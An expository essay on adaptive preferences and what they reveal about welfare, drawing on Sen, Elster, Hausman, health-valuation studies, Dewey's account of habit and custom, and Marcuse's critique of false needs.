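# Adaptive preferences: how social practices shape what people value, and what that means for judging their welfare

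## What preferences are supposed to show about a person's welfare

Adaptive preferences are preferences that people form or change in response to limited options or to the norms of their surroundings. A preference ranks one option above another. Calling a preference adaptive describes its origin and does not imply that anything is wrong with it. The subject drew wide attention in the 1980s. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated it with what became its best-known image, the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen used it to criticize colleagues who judged welfare by how happy or satisfied people are. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The dispute is over what a person's preferences can show about her welfare, given that her circumstances helped shape them.

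In a case of the kind Sen had in mind, a woman works by the day on other people's land. She never went to school, she eats too little, and everyone she knows lives much as she does. When an interviewer asks how satisfied she is with her life, she says she is content. She means it, and isn't answering out of fear or politeness. Sen thought it a serious ethical mistake to count the losses of such people as small because they have learned, in order to go on living, to take pleasure in small mercies. But Van der Deijl (2017) points out in *Which Problem of Adaptation?* that Sen did not specify exactly why it is a mistake. The labourer might be happy and still badly off, or she might be less happy than she reports. Some philosophers and happiness researchers reply that nothing has gone wrong, and that a woman who makes peace with her life has to that extent improved it.

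### Stated and revealed preference

Her answer, "I am content," is strictly a rating of one life rather than a preference, which places one life above another. Researchers learn people's stated preferences from what they say and infer their revealed preferences from what they choose.

*Patient Preferences for Longer or More Frequent In-Center Hemodialysis Regimens* reports a study of stated preferences in which 183 dialysis patients chose between treatment schedules that differed in survival, quality of life and the number of weekly sessions. From these choices, researchers estimated that patients would give up about two years of life to avoid a fourth weekly session. The estimate leaves out 70 of the 183, who chose three four-hour sessions a week every time, whatever the alternative offered. Their choices are compatible with knowing what suited them, but also with having stopped considering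 anything else.

Revealed preference has a limit that matters more for the labourer. When she goes to the fields each morning, an observer can infer that she prefers the fields to her alternatives, which may be begging or hunger. The observer can't infer how she ranks field work against teaching, because nobody has offered her a post as a teacher. Her choices show only how she ranks options inside her feasible set, the options she can actually choose or believes she can. A researcher can ask her about options outside that set, but her answer has no consequences for her.

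Jeremy Bentham hoped that social scientists would one day measure pleasure and pain from moment to moment and judge policies by the total. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, recount how economists lost faith in this programme early in the twentieth century, partly because they could not measure happiness and partly because they doubted that people were maximising it. Economists turned instead to preferences, understood as a bare ranking of options, which Paul Samuelson argued they could infer from choices. Governments came to use preferences too. In Britain, Loewenstein and Ubel note, decisions about paying for new drugs draw on surveys in which members of the public say how much money or time they would give up to be rid of a condition. Developers also train AI models on human preferences, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based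 Value-alignment*, describes their usual assumption that a system that behaves in line with people's preferences will also behave in line with their values.

There are better reasons than convenience for judging people's welfare by their preferences. In *What good is happiness?*, Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008) appeal to respect, arguing that a life should be judged by the considered view of the person living it. They call this principle individual sovereignty. People also know things about their own lives that government officials don't, and the officials who would overrule them are hardly neutral. Loewenstein and Ubel mention special interests, short terms of office and gerrymandered districts. The economist Richard Layard warned that anyone who accepts the idea of false consciousness will end up playing God.

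Adaptation weakens some of these reasons more than others. It most weakens the claim of superior knowledge, since the labourer knows her own life well but knows almost nothing about the life she did not have. It barely weakens the distrust of officials, because even if her judgement is poor, the district commissioner's may be worse. Respect is a reason not to override her, but it is not a reason to believe that she is doing well.

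### Preference as welfare, and preference as evidence of welfare

Anyone who judges a person's welfare by her preferences relies on one of two claims. The stronger claim is that her welfare consists in having her preferences satisfied. The weaker claim is that her welfare consists in something else, and her preferences are evidence of it.

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) reject the stronger claim that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. People often prefer things for reasons other than their own interest, and even self-interested people may prefer what is worse for them if their beliefs are false. But when people care about their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences are reliable indicators of what is good for them, which Hausman and McPherson think is all welfare economics needs. The stronger claim still has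 defenders, who usually restrict it to informed preferences. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* is a recent example.

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the conditions under which Hausman would accept a person's choice as evidence of what is good for her. She must have true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, be competent to judge what promotes her well-being, and choose for the sake of her own well-being. Hersch gives the example of a drink laced with arsenic. A person may drink it because she has never heard of arsenic, because she is too distressed to judge whether dying would be bad for her, or because, knowing what she is doing, she wants to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned. Her choice does not show that the drink was good for her in any of these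 cases.

The labourer may meet the first two of these conditions. Her beliefs about the feasible alternatives may be true, since there are few and she knows them all, and her choices may well aim at her own good. (The dominated housewife, another of Sen's examples, could fail the second condition if she has learned to put everyone else first.) Whether the labourer's preferences are evidence of her welfare therefore depends almost entirely on whether she is a competent judge, which is the point in dispute. Hausman proposes to check competence without any theory of welfare, by relying on platitudes such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it. Such platitudes are enough to assess her hunger, but they help much less in deciding whether village life is worse for her than a clerk's job in a distant city.

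Hersch also objects that platitudes support other measures equally well, including satisfaction surveys, calorie intake, literacy and life expectancy, and that Hausman has given no reason to rely on preferences when these measures conflict. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, likewise finds the evidential defence incomplete. Hersch's objection is strongest when preferences have adapted, because the measures then do conflict, as when the labourer reports contentment but is underfed.

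If preferences matter only as evidence of welfare, they should count for little when they are not good evidence. Hausman (2012) accepts this in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* and concludes that there is little reason to satisfy such preferences. Someone who thinks a democratic government should do what people want, whether or not it benefits them, will reject this conclusion.

### What adaptation threatens in each theory of welfare

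How much adaptation weakens the link between a person's preferences and their welfare depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division of theories of welfare into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. If the labourer really enjoys her days, a hedonist has to accept that they are going well for her and that adaptation has done her good. But adaptation may make her report of how she feels unreliable. Van der Deijl regards this as the more pressing difficulty, and cites Daniel Haybron's suggestion that some things may stay unpleasant while our awareness of the unpleasantness fades. Van der Deijl also doubts that many deprived people are as happy as the philosophical examples require. They fall ill, overwork, lose loved ones early and tend to die sooner, and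 a hedonist can count all of that against their lives without relying on Sen's argument.

The problem is more serious for desire theorists, who hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, because adaptation changes the standard itself. The encyclopedia entry describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age and can stay or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of the other two lives, so he stays, and he gets what he wants, though his life might have gone better outside. The usual repair is to count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. But according to the entry, a desire theory requires that the person actually have the desire, so giving the monk a garden that he would want only if he knew more does not benefit him while he doesn't want it. By the same reasoning, the labourer gains nothing from a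 school until she wants one, at least if she would not want what schooling leads to either.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. (Sen and Martha Nussbaum look instead to real opportunities, which they call capabilities.) On an objective-list theory, the labourer's feelings cannot reduce the value of what she lacks. But the theory also discounts her testimony and may diminish her standing, since somebody has to write the list, and critics call such theories élitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. However, the labourer may have stopped wanting several of these goods, so the hybrid faces the same problem as desire theories.

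### From conditions of life to a judgement of welfare

Between the labourer's circumstances and a verdict on her welfare there are several steps:

conditions of life → formation of the preference → choice or statement → observer's inference → judgement of welfare

Each step can fail while the others hold. She may not want to go to a clinic because she never learned that it could treat her cough. She may want to go but tell the landlord's nephew that she needs nothing. An economist may record that she likes field work when she has only chosen it over begging. Or the economist may get her ranking right and still be wrong to conclude that she is well off.

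Fleurbaey and colleagues have a small model of the middle of this chain. Let *f* stand for the life a person leads, described by her health, income, feelings and so on. Let *R* stand for her ranking of possible lives, and *A* for her frame of reference, which includes her aspirations and depends on her past and on the people she compares herself with. Her satisfaction σ depends on all of these, and the answer *S* that she gives in a survey depends on her satisfaction plus a disturbance *d*, such as the mood of the day or the good looks of the interviewer:

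σ = σ(*f*, *R*, *A*)

*S* = *S*(σ, *d*)

A person's satisfaction can therefore stay level while her life gets worse by her own ranking, if her aspirations fall far enough. Fleurbaey and colleagues imagine a typical Icelander who went to university, can expect to live 81.5 years and has $36,510 to live on, and a typical Sierra Leonean who never went to school, can expect to live 41.8 years and has $806. If both had adapted and were equally satisfied, both would very probably still prefer the Icelandic life. An economist who judged the two lives equally good because the satisfaction scores were equal would be contradicting both people. Although this is a thought experiment, not a survey, it shows that a satisfaction score and a preference are different things.

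### Adapted ratings and adapted rankings

"Adaptation" can mean a change in how a person rates her life or a change in how she ranks the alternatives, and the two should be distinguished. For example, a woman might rate her life at 8 out of 10 before an illness, at 5 just after it begins, and at 8 again two years later, although she is still ill and would still give up a great deal for a cure. Her ratings have adapted, but she still ranks health above illness. If she said she would not give up even a week of her life to be cured, her ranking would have changed too.

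Measuring welfare by preferences can lead to quite different conclusions from measuring it by happiness. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a survey in which people with a colostomy, a surgical opening through which the bowel empties into a bag, reported moods similar to other people's. The researchers also asked them to imagine that they had ten years to live and to say how much of that time they would give up to live the rest with normal bowels, a method known as the time trade-off. The median answer was 18 months. In an older study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys. Hausman (2010) argues on more general grounds that economists do better to measure welfare by preferences than by happiness.

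A person's rating may recover because she feels better or because "8" now means something different to her. To distinguish these explanations, Loewenstein, Ubel and their collaborators asked patients with diabetes or emphysema, and healthy people, to rate 26 other circumstances, from dandruff and a long commute to quadriplegia. The patients used the scale in much the same way as everyone else, which suggests that they really had adapted. But they also ranked their own illness as less severe, relative to the other circumstances, than healthy people did. Either living with the disease had changed what they minded, or they had learned something from it that healthy people did not know.

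The time trade-off doesn't reliably reveal a ranking that adaptation has left unchanged, either. *Misremembering colostomies?* compares 195 current and former colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since regained normal bowel function, with 567 members of the public. On the time trade-off, former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as people who had never had one. The researchers suspect that former patients were applying a theory of how the colostomy had affected their lives instead of remembering it. But the difference could equally arise because current patients had come to mind the colostomy less. In the interviews with Australian adults for *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, some participants also said they were willing to give up years of life because they worried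 about being a burden, which is not obviously a judgement about their own welfare.

To find out which change the labourer has undergone, the interviewer needs to ask instead whether she would take a life with schooling and enough to eat if she could have it. If she would take it at once, one can call her deprived without overruling her. If she understands the offer and turns it down, the case is much harder, because her ranking may have adapted to what she could get or she may simply value the life she has, and her answer alone will not show which. Similarly, many disabled people deny that their disability is a disadvantage. *Disability, rationality, and justice* treats pervasive mistrust of such testimony as an injustice in its own right, but allows that oppression may go unrecognised if everyone takes contented reports at face value. Fleurbaey and colleagues want economists to go by people's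 own rankings, but they do not claim that every ranking deserves this respect, and they concede that some people may have got theirs from "questionable social customs".

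## How custom turns impulses into desires: Dewey

Fleurbaey and colleagues concede that people can get their rankings from questionable customs. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1922) set out to explain how customs form the desires and beliefs of the people born into them. He uses "habit" to mean an acquired disposition to act in a certain way, and a custom is a habit that a group shares and passes on. His evidence comes from everyday observation of small children and a good deal of history, rather than from experiments.

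### From impulse to desire

Dewey starts from impulses, unlearned tendencies to act that have no definite aim until other people respond to them. A newborn cries when it is hungry, but it does not cry in order to be fed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* uses this case to show how a desire develops. When an adult feeds the baby, its hunger stops. In time the baby connects crying with relief and begins to cry because it expects milk. It now has a desire, because it is acting with an end in view. A child whose parents answer every cry will develop different wants from a child whose parents answer only some.

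The adults already have habits, which give their responses a pattern. A child just starting on solid food may be willing to eat almost anything. But every society counts only some things as food, and keeps certain foods for guests, birthdays or animals. The child comes to like some foods and be disgusted by others, and these reactions feel entirely her own.

Anger is Dewey's main example. A tiger's anger is useful in attack and defence. Without other people's responses, a human infant's anger is a physical spasm, "as meaningless as a gust of wind on a mud puddle." Depending on those responses, it becomes sullenness, irritation, murderous revenge or blazing indignation. Dewey contrasts a child who lashes out at bigger playmates and gets hurt with one who lashes out at smaller children and learns how to get his own way. He thinks it lazy to attribute both children's behaviour to a single force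 called anger. A burst of anger may even become part of a lasting conviction that some injustice needs remedying.

Adults also shape conduct by naming it. A child who grabs food is doing nothing wrong as far as he knows. The adults call him greedy, partly to make him stop, and he gradually learns to see his behavior as they do.

Fear can develop in just as many directions. It can become cowardice, caution, reverence for superiors or respect for equals, and it can make a person credulous or sceptical. Which of these happens depends on how fear combines with other impulses, and on what the people around a child encourage or forbid. A day labourer's deference to her landlord and a trade unionist's wariness of his employer may have developed from much the same reactions in infancy.

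Later in the book Dewey complicates this picture by denying that fear is a single impulse. Fear of the dark and fear of the dentist share some bodily reactions, such as shrinking back, but they respond to different things and have different consequences. Aeroplanes and high explosives had recently produced a new fear.

This is why Dewey says that impulses come first in time but are secondary in conduct. An infant left alone with its impulses would die within hours. It survives and learns specific ways of acting only through people who already have habits, so by the time it has preferences, those habits have helped to form them. Dewey compares this with learning to talk, where fond relatives pick up a few of a child's invented words while the child learns an entire language from them. He takes that ratio as a fair measure of how much individuals shape custom compared with how much custom shapes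 individuals. Impulses still matter to him because any change in a habit has to start with them.

### Customs mistaken for human nature

Dewey also argues from the diversity of institutions. He thinks people everywhere start with practically the same impulses, yet they have produced human sacrifice in Peru, the tenderness of St Francis, the war dances of the Comanche and the British Parliament. A cause that is the same everywhere cannot explain such different effects, so one has to look at what each society has done with the impulses.

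Dewey's argument explains why people's desires differ, but it leaves open how many desires they share because they have the same impulses. He chose his examples for their contrasts, so they can't settle that question. Custom may determine what people eat, and with whom, without determining whether they mind going hungry. Dewey allows that hunger is an unqualified natural impulse in someone who is starving. Village custom probably has much less influence on the labourer's wish for enough to eat than on any indifference she has to school.

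People who live within a custom easily mistake it for human nature. Aristotle believed that some people were born to plan and command and others only to obey, so he concluded that slavery was natural. Dewey wrote in 1922 that slavery was by then clearly understood as a social condition, not a psychological necessity, but that "worldlywise Aristotles" still called war and the wage system natural.

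Some argued that people must have an instinct for war because they have always fought. Dewey compares this to the old explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He accepts that people are pugnacious, but says that vanity, fear, loyalty, love of home and a wish to escape the restrictions of peace also contribute to war, and that all of these can find other outlets. He thinks modern wars start for political and economic reasons, and that leaders appeal to the old passions only afterwards, to keep the soldiers going. If Dewey is right, the war itself may produce a soldier's enthusiasm, which is therefore poor evidence that the soldier wanted a war.

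Of Dewey's examples, the wage system is the closest to the economist's use of preferences. Economists assumed that people found labour unpleasant and avoided it unless someone paid them. Dewey replies that healthy people find it hard to do nothing, that children acquire laziness, and that nobody says explorers, artists or physicians work only when bribed. The economists had noticed a real dislike of industrial work as employers then organised it, rather than of work in general. Workers tended machines for purposes they had no share in choosing. According to Dewey, they cared less about getting rich than about having security, because their jobs were precarious, and a good time, because their work was drudgery.

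A survey of those workers might have found that they cared a lot about steady pay and very little about having a say in how the factory was run. They could have answered honestly, and an owner could then have cited their answers as a reason to leave the factory as it was, even though the factory had helped to shape those answers.

### Docility, and habits that outlast their conditions

Customs last because each generation teaches them to people who are too young to judge them. Dewey calls the young plastic, meaning that experience can still change how they act, and docile, which in its best sense means able to learn. Adults tend to treat this ability as a willingness to copy. They instil habits that carry strong feeling and little understanding, and these are most ingrained in morals, religion and politics, where Dewey thinks people most need to think critically. A child also learns to pretend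 to accept rules that make no sense to him, to get his own way without trouble. Some of the earliest preferences he states may therefore be insincere.

People in authority benefit from this. They make plans that others carry out, and they praise obedience as loyalty or team spirit. But Dewey thinks social divisions arose by accident and some people then took advantage of them. He rejects the idea that anyone designed moral rules to gain power. The labourer may well have learned obedience from parents who sincerely believed in it and gained nothing from it, even if the landlord benefited.

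Habits formed this early can outlast the institutions that formed them. A revolution may quickly abolish laws and offices, but people keep their old judgments and expectations, and they fit the new arrangements to their old ideas. Dewey's example is the American judge who interprets a new statute in light of the old common law until little of the intended change is left. He thinks a revolution's moral effects usually appear only after a generation has grown up under the new conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example, in which a group stops eating a food because a disaster once followed a meal of it, and still avoids the food after everyone has forgotten the disaster. Dewey had no figures for how long this lag lasts, but researchers have since looked for it in people's attitudes after regime changes.

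Because habits change more slowly than circumstances, anyone who judges welfare by preferences may be relying on preferences formed under conditions that no longer exist. Suppose a free evening school opens in the labourer's village and provides a meal, but she stays away. When she was a girl, lessons would have cost her family a day's wages and led to no job. Neither is true now, but she still thinks of school as something for other people. An observer who concludes from her choice that schooling would do little for her is relying on a judgement that fitted the village thirty years ago. Offering someone an option is normally a good way to find out whether she wants it, but a refusal in the first year shows much less when the habit is old.

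However, an outdated preference can also be better evidence of a person's welfare than one that has adapted to present conditions. Dewey describes a person whose habits still embody a good that his surroundings no longer provide. A farmer who lost her land last year and wants it back has a preference that fits the options she used to have. In ten years she may have stopped wanting the land, and an economist who interviewed her then would find less sign of a loss. So besides knowing that a preference is old, one needs to know which conditions it came from and whether the person learned anything from them about the option she is now judging.

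Dewey's account of choice raises a further problem for revealed preference. He thinks people deliberate because they have too many preferences, some of them incompatible. They imagine one course of action after another until they find one that lets them act. Their choice shows which combination of preferences they acted on that time, but they might have acted on another in slightly different circumstances. An economist who infers a settled ranking from the choice may assume that their preferences were more ordered than they were.

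### Is there an untouched preference underneath?

On Dewey's account, people have no preferences that predate social influence, so we cannot correct for that influence by finding out what they wanted before it. They do have impulses beneath their habits, and rigid customs leave many of these without a regular outlet. Suppressing impulses does not get rid of them, and they may come out in drinking, daydreams or sudden rage. But an impulse has no definite object, and anything that discharges it will do. If the labourer is restless, that may be a sign that something is wrong with her life, but it is not a hidden wish to be a teacher. Dewey calls the release of impulse "an opportunity, not an end," since someone still has to work out what to do with it.

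Full information, the usual repair for desire theories of welfare, does not remove the influence of habit either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most informed-desire theorists hold a person's character fixed and change only what she knows and how well she reasons. But her character consists largely of habits, most of them formed by custom. A woman brought up to put everyone else first could learn every relevant fact about her alternatives and still put everyone else first. Dewey would also ask whether she could approve, on reflection, of being a person with such desires. He treats even that approval only as evidence of what is good for her, and further experience may overturn it.

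If society has helped shape every adult desire, its influence can't be what is wrong with some of them. Anyone who objects to the labourer's wish to stay in the village because her upbringing produced it must also object to her cousin's wish to leave and the reformer's belief in schools. Dewey makes a similar point about selfishness. Society shapes even the desires of a man who seems to have turned his back on it to pursue money, since money is a social institution and he wants it largely because other people admire those who have it. A social origin doesn't show that a desire is good, either. Nobody planned language, but people don't think less of it for that and instead ask how well it serves them now.

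This argument has limits, because every desire has a social history, but some histories give a person better reason to trust the result than others. A student taught by a good chemistry teacher and one taught by a fraud both got their beliefs from somebody else, but the first has better reason to trust them. Similarly, if a girl stopped wanting lessons because her father beat her whenever she asked for them, that is a serious objection to her preference. The objection requires facts about what happened to her and what it kept her from finding out. It is not enough to say that society shaped her preference, because that is true of everyone.

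### Habits that stay open to revision

Dewey tells good formation from bad by the kind of habit it produces. He distinguishes routine habits, which repeat what worked before, from intelligent ones, which a person can adjust to new conditions. Both are largely automatic. A violinist couldn't play if she had to think about every finger movement, but she varies how she plays the music, while a mechanical player repeats the same movements. Dewey would judge any social arrangement by its effect on people's impulses and habits, including whether it makes them rigid or flexible and whether it makes them more or less perceptive. Pedwell (2025), in *Habit Speculative Pragmatism and Social Transformation*, draws on this tradition to argue that habits can also help people change society.

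Willingly accepting one's situation is not enough by this standard. Tolstoy had said that an ox is a slave while it chafes at the yoke and free once it pulls of its own accord. Dewey answers that the ox really accepts the stall and the hay, and puts up with the yoke because it comes with them. He would call the ox free if it could foresee the harvest and pulled for the sake of it. The labourer might likewise be content with field work because she needs it to eat, or because she takes pride in the crop and knows what it is for. Asking how satisfied she is will not distinguish the two.

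To produce habits of the better kind, a society must escape what Dewey calls a vicious circle. People can change their habits only by redirecting their impulses, but their existing habits direct those impulses. He mainly hopes to do this by educating children, whose habits have not yet set. Schools could teach them to experiment and to judge for themselves, although he admits that the schools of his time largely served national and economic interests. Adults do not have to agree first on what a better society would look like. He thinks that if they taught children to fit a fixed ideal, they would probably just replace one rigidity with another. In *Education as Growth*, a chapter of his earlier book *Democracy and Education*, he even says that education has no end beyond itself.

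Customs also conflict, which gives adults a chance to change too. Someone who moves between church, business and a circle of friends may find that one group praises what another condemns, and start to question both views. The labourer has met little of this conflict in her village. A cousin home from the city might unsettle her ideas more than a government leaflet would.

A preference that someone can revise is better evidence of her welfare than one she cannot. The evidence is stronger if she has had real chances to find out that she was wrong and still holds the preference. But open-minded people can still make mistakes, and Dewey accepts that even an unreflective custom can suit a society's needs. A village that avoids a contaminated well because of a taboo, for example, is better off. Dewey judges such cases by a separate test, based on the consequences of acting on a desire.

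A critic could also say that a liking for flexible habits is itself only a custom, one that suited an American reformer in 1922. Dewey's best reply is that conditions change, so any fixed habit will eventually stop suiting them. This reply is strong in the labourer's case, because a school has just opened in her village, but weaker for the monk from the earlier example if his monastery has run the same way for centuries and is likely to continue. Dewey would say that the monk is still missing something, because he holds that a person's good lies in growth, which means coming to find more meaning in what one does. But that is a theory of welfare, and the monk may reasonably ask why he should accept it.

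## How people come to want what keeps them dominated: Marcuse

Dewey thought that people in authority benefit from other people's docile habits without having designed them. Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979), a German philosopher who fled to the United States in 1934, thought the interests of the powerful explained more of what everyone else wants than Dewey did. In a preface to Marcuse's *Eros and Civilization* (1956), Douglas Kellner recalls asking him why he had turned to Freud. Marcuse answered that he wanted to understand why revolutionary consciousness had failed to develop, and why people conformed to fascism, Stalinism and consumer capitalism. He came to think that a society can lead people to want things that keep it as it is.

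### Domination in the form of self-control

"Freedom and Freud's Theory of Instincts", a lecture printed in Marcuse's *Five Lectures* (1970), defines a person as dominated when someone or something prescribes her goals and the means of reaching them, and she carries them out as prescribed. Other people, nature or things can dominate her. She can also dominate herself, and then the domination looks like autonomy.

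Marcuse uses Freud's idea of the superego to explain how this happens. A small boy obeys his father because he has to. In time, the commands of his father and later authorities become his conscience, or superego. Thirty years later, he gets up at five for a job he dislikes and would be ashamed to stay in bed. No one is supervising him, and he regards his discipline as his own achievement.

Marcuse admits that on this definition almost everything people do is dominated. He therefore treats freedom as a form of domination, the form in which the available means satisfy people's needs with the least displeasure and renunciation. How low that minimum can go depends on what a society can produce. Treating freedom this way sounds paradoxical, but it lets him compare how much a society makes people give up with how much it would have to.

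In Freud's theory, people begin life under the pleasure principle, seeking immediate satisfaction. The world is too poor to provide it, so they learn to wait, work and do without, which Freud called living under the reality principle. He concluded that civilization must always require people to give up much of their happiness.

Marcuse replies that Freud mistook a particular way of organizing scarcity for scarcity itself. Societies, he argues, have never distributed goods according to need or organized work to meet needs best. He therefore distinguishes basic repression from surplus repression. Basic repression is the restraint that people need in order to live together in a civilization. Surplus repression is the further restraint that social domination requires, and his examples include a hierarchical division of labour and public control over private life. The performance principle is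 his name for the form that the reality principle takes in a society that ranks its members by their competitive economic performance.

Marcuse doesn't regard all restraint as a loss, since people who can master their impulses often enjoy things more. He also distinguishes domination from rational authority, which rests on knowledge and covers only what the whole group needs, as when a surgeon directs an operation. He now defines domination as what a group or individual exercises to keep a privileged position. This definition is narrower than the one in the lecture because it excludes domination by nature, which has no privileges to protect. His later criticism of industrial society depends mostly on the narrower definition.

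Marcuse uses some arithmetic to show how little free time work leaves. If work and travel take ten hours a day, and sleep and meals another ten, a person has four hours to himself. Whether the ten hours of work involve surplus repression depends on how many of them the society needs. If five would support everyone equally well, much of the discipline behind the other five would be surplus. But it is hard to say how much hierarchy a railway or a hospital requires, and Marcuse offers no way to measure it. He also says that basic and surplus repression have always been intertwined.

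People may not notice surplus repression. In the normal case, Marcuse writes, a person "desires what he is supposed to desire" and is often very happy. Enjoying his free hours enables him to return to work, and his work helps maintain the arrangement that limits those hours.

### How the goods change what people want

In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) describes how people in rich industrial societies come to want what keeps them dominated. His account doesn't fit the labourer, whose village gives her very little, and he acknowledges that there are large areas where these tendencies do not yet prevail. It might fit a cousin of hers who has moved to the city, assembles motorcycles in a factory, and has bought one on credit.

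The process starts with real benefits. The cousin eats better than he did in the village and can visit his mother on Sundays. Marcuse calls the life that industrial society offers a good one, much better than before, and thinks this is why people resist changing it.

People acquire attitudes and habits along with the goods. The cousin has instalments to pay, so he takes overtime. He follows the new models and begins to judge other men by what they ride. Marcuse thinks products tie consumers to producers in this way, and through the producers to the whole society. He also thinks advertising matters less once the products have become a way of life.

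Next, the needs become the person's own. Nobody has to tell the cousin to want a better motorcycle, and he would be offended to hear that the wish was not really his. Marcuse writes that people "find their soul in their automobile", their hi-fi set and their kitchen equipment. He thinks this identification is real but denies that it makes the needs autonomous, because when people want what they were made to want without being prompted, this shows only how well the controls work.

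People then lose sight of the difference between what they have and what they could have, which Marcuse considers the decisive change. A worker and his boss watch the same television programme and visit the same resorts, and a typist is as attractively made up as her employer's daughter. Marcuse concludes that people at the bottom now share the needs that help preserve the established order, not that classes are disappearing. The cousin compares this year's motorcycle with last year's, but not his sixty-hour week with the thirty hours that might be enough if the factory were organized differently.

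Finally, opposition comes to look irrational. When living standards are rising, a person who refuses to go along gains nothing obvious and may lose his job, so other people think he is neurotic. Ideas that go beyond the existing order are rejected or reinterpreted to fit it. Marcuse thought that Zen and the beat way of life had already become harmless parts of the society they were supposed to reject.

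### Why "introjection" no longer fits

Psychoanalysts use "introjection" for the process by which a person makes something external part of her own mind. A boy who turns his father's commands into a conscience has introjected them. Marcuse first uses the word for what industrial society does to people, then doubts that it still applies. Introjection requires an inner life distinct from outside demands and possibly opposed to them, as when a man resents his own strict conscience. Marcuse thinks that mass production and mass distribution have reduced this private space, and that outside groups and the media have taken over much of the family's part in raising children. He argues that people now identify with their society immediately, almost mechanically, which he calls mimesis, or imitation.

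The change from introjection to mimesis makes welfare harder to judge. People who had introjected their society's demands might show signs of conflict, such as guilt or a grudge against the foreman. With mimesis there may be no such signs, so an observer could infer nothing from the absence of complaint. Marcuse's claim would also be very difficult to disprove, because a contented worker and a completely absorbed one would behave the same way.

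Marcuse offers little evidence that the change has taken place. He says that he rarely gives specific references, and points readers to the sociologist C. Wright Mills and to popular books such as Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*. He adds that perhaps the most telling evidence comes from watching television or listening to AM radio for an hour on a couple of days without shutting off the commercials. This would show what broadcasters were sending out, but not how it affected the audience. Researchers have since surveyed disadvantaged people on whether they defend the system they live under, which comes closer to a test.

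### Why domination looks like reason

Legitimation is the process by which people come to accept their social order as rightful or reasonable. Kings justified their power by appealing to God, and landlords by appealing to tradition. Marcuse thinks advanced industrial societies rely on productivity and technical efficiency instead.

Marcuse begins his sixth chapter with a change in what people depend on. A serf depended on a lord, a particular man who took part of the harvest, and the serf could ask what right he had to it. An industrial worker depends on economic laws and the market, which seem to be nobody's doing. If a worker in a motorcycle factory asks why the assembly line runs so fast, the manager can show him the cost per motorcycle and what a competitor in the next city charges. The manager may be telling the truth, and he may have no more choice than the worker.

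The figures justify the speed only if we assume that the factory must produce as many motorcycles as possible at the lowest cost. The cousin had no part in choosing that goal, which does not appear in the calculation. This is how, in Marcuse's words, technology provides "the great legitimation" of expanding political power. People experience their lack of freedom as submission to a technical apparatus that makes life more comfortable, so it seems neither irrational nor political to them. Marcuse says that the web of domination has become "the web of Reason itself". Anyone who objects appears to be objecting to efficiency or comfort.

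Marcuse thinks each step of the reasoning may be rational while the society as a whole is not. His main example is a society that grows richer as it prepares for nuclear war. But this point is easy to exaggerate, because some limits really are technical. A worker who wants the line to run at half speed for the same pay may be asking for something the factory can't afford. We can tell such limits from political choices only by finding out what would happen under another arrangement. Marcuse also argues that the concepts of modern science suited it to domination from the start. That claim is much more disputable, and his argument about preferences doesn't depend on it.

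### Real satisfaction, and what it is evidence of

Marcuse calls needs false when particular social interests impose them to keep people repressed, and when the needs perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He includes most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. Satisfying a false need may be very pleasant, but he argues that this pleasure is no reason to protect the arrangement if it prevents people from seeing what is wrong with their society and how they might fix it. He calls the result "euphoria in unhappiness".

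The argument doesn't require the cousin to be secretly miserable, although this phrase suggests that he is. His Sunday ride can be exactly as enjoyable as he says and can make his life better. But his enjoyment doesn't show that the arrangement is a good one, because the factory that sold him the motorcycle also helped to create his wish for one. An economist who counts satisfied preferences credits the arrangement with meeting that want, but doesn't ask what the cousin might have wanted, and had, under a different arrangement.

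Elster makes the related point in his essay "Sour Grapes" that an instrument measuring pleasure might not distinguish the satisfaction of someone who has resigned herself from that of someone who has got what she autonomously wanted. The labourer and her cousin could therefore score the same for contentment, although she has learned to do without things and he has learned to want more of them.

A hedonist can accept much of this, and would ask only whether another arrangement would give the cousin more enjoyment. But Marcuse's definition also covers harm to other people. He says that society must undo false needs for the sake of both the happy individual and "all those whose misery is the price of his satisfaction". Suppose the cousin's motorcycle is cheap because miners elsewhere work in terrible conditions. His need for it may then be false in Marcuse's sense even if satisfying it is good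 for him. Examining the cousin's welfare would not reveal the injustice to the miners. So whether a need is false and whether satisfying it benefits the person are separate questions, although Marcuse often treats them together.

### Are socially produced wants less important?

Three years before *One-Dimensional Man*, the economist Friedrich Hayek criticized a similar argument in John Kenneth Galbraith's *The Affluent Society*, in an essay reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (DiLorenzo, 2025). Galbraith argued that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, so those wants can't be urgent. Hayek accepts, as Dewey did, that most wants have a social origin, but says Galbraith's conclusion doesn't follow. Probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. Nobody felt a need for literature before somebody produced it, and Hayek says his own taste for Jane Austen did not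 originate with him. Schools deliberately give children a taste for books. If being socially produced made a want unimportant, the want for literature would be unimportant too.

Marcuse can agree with all of this. He says that human needs beyond the biological level "have always been preconditioned." He objects to some needs because of what they perpetuate, so a love of Austen doesn't become false just because a teacher encouraged it.

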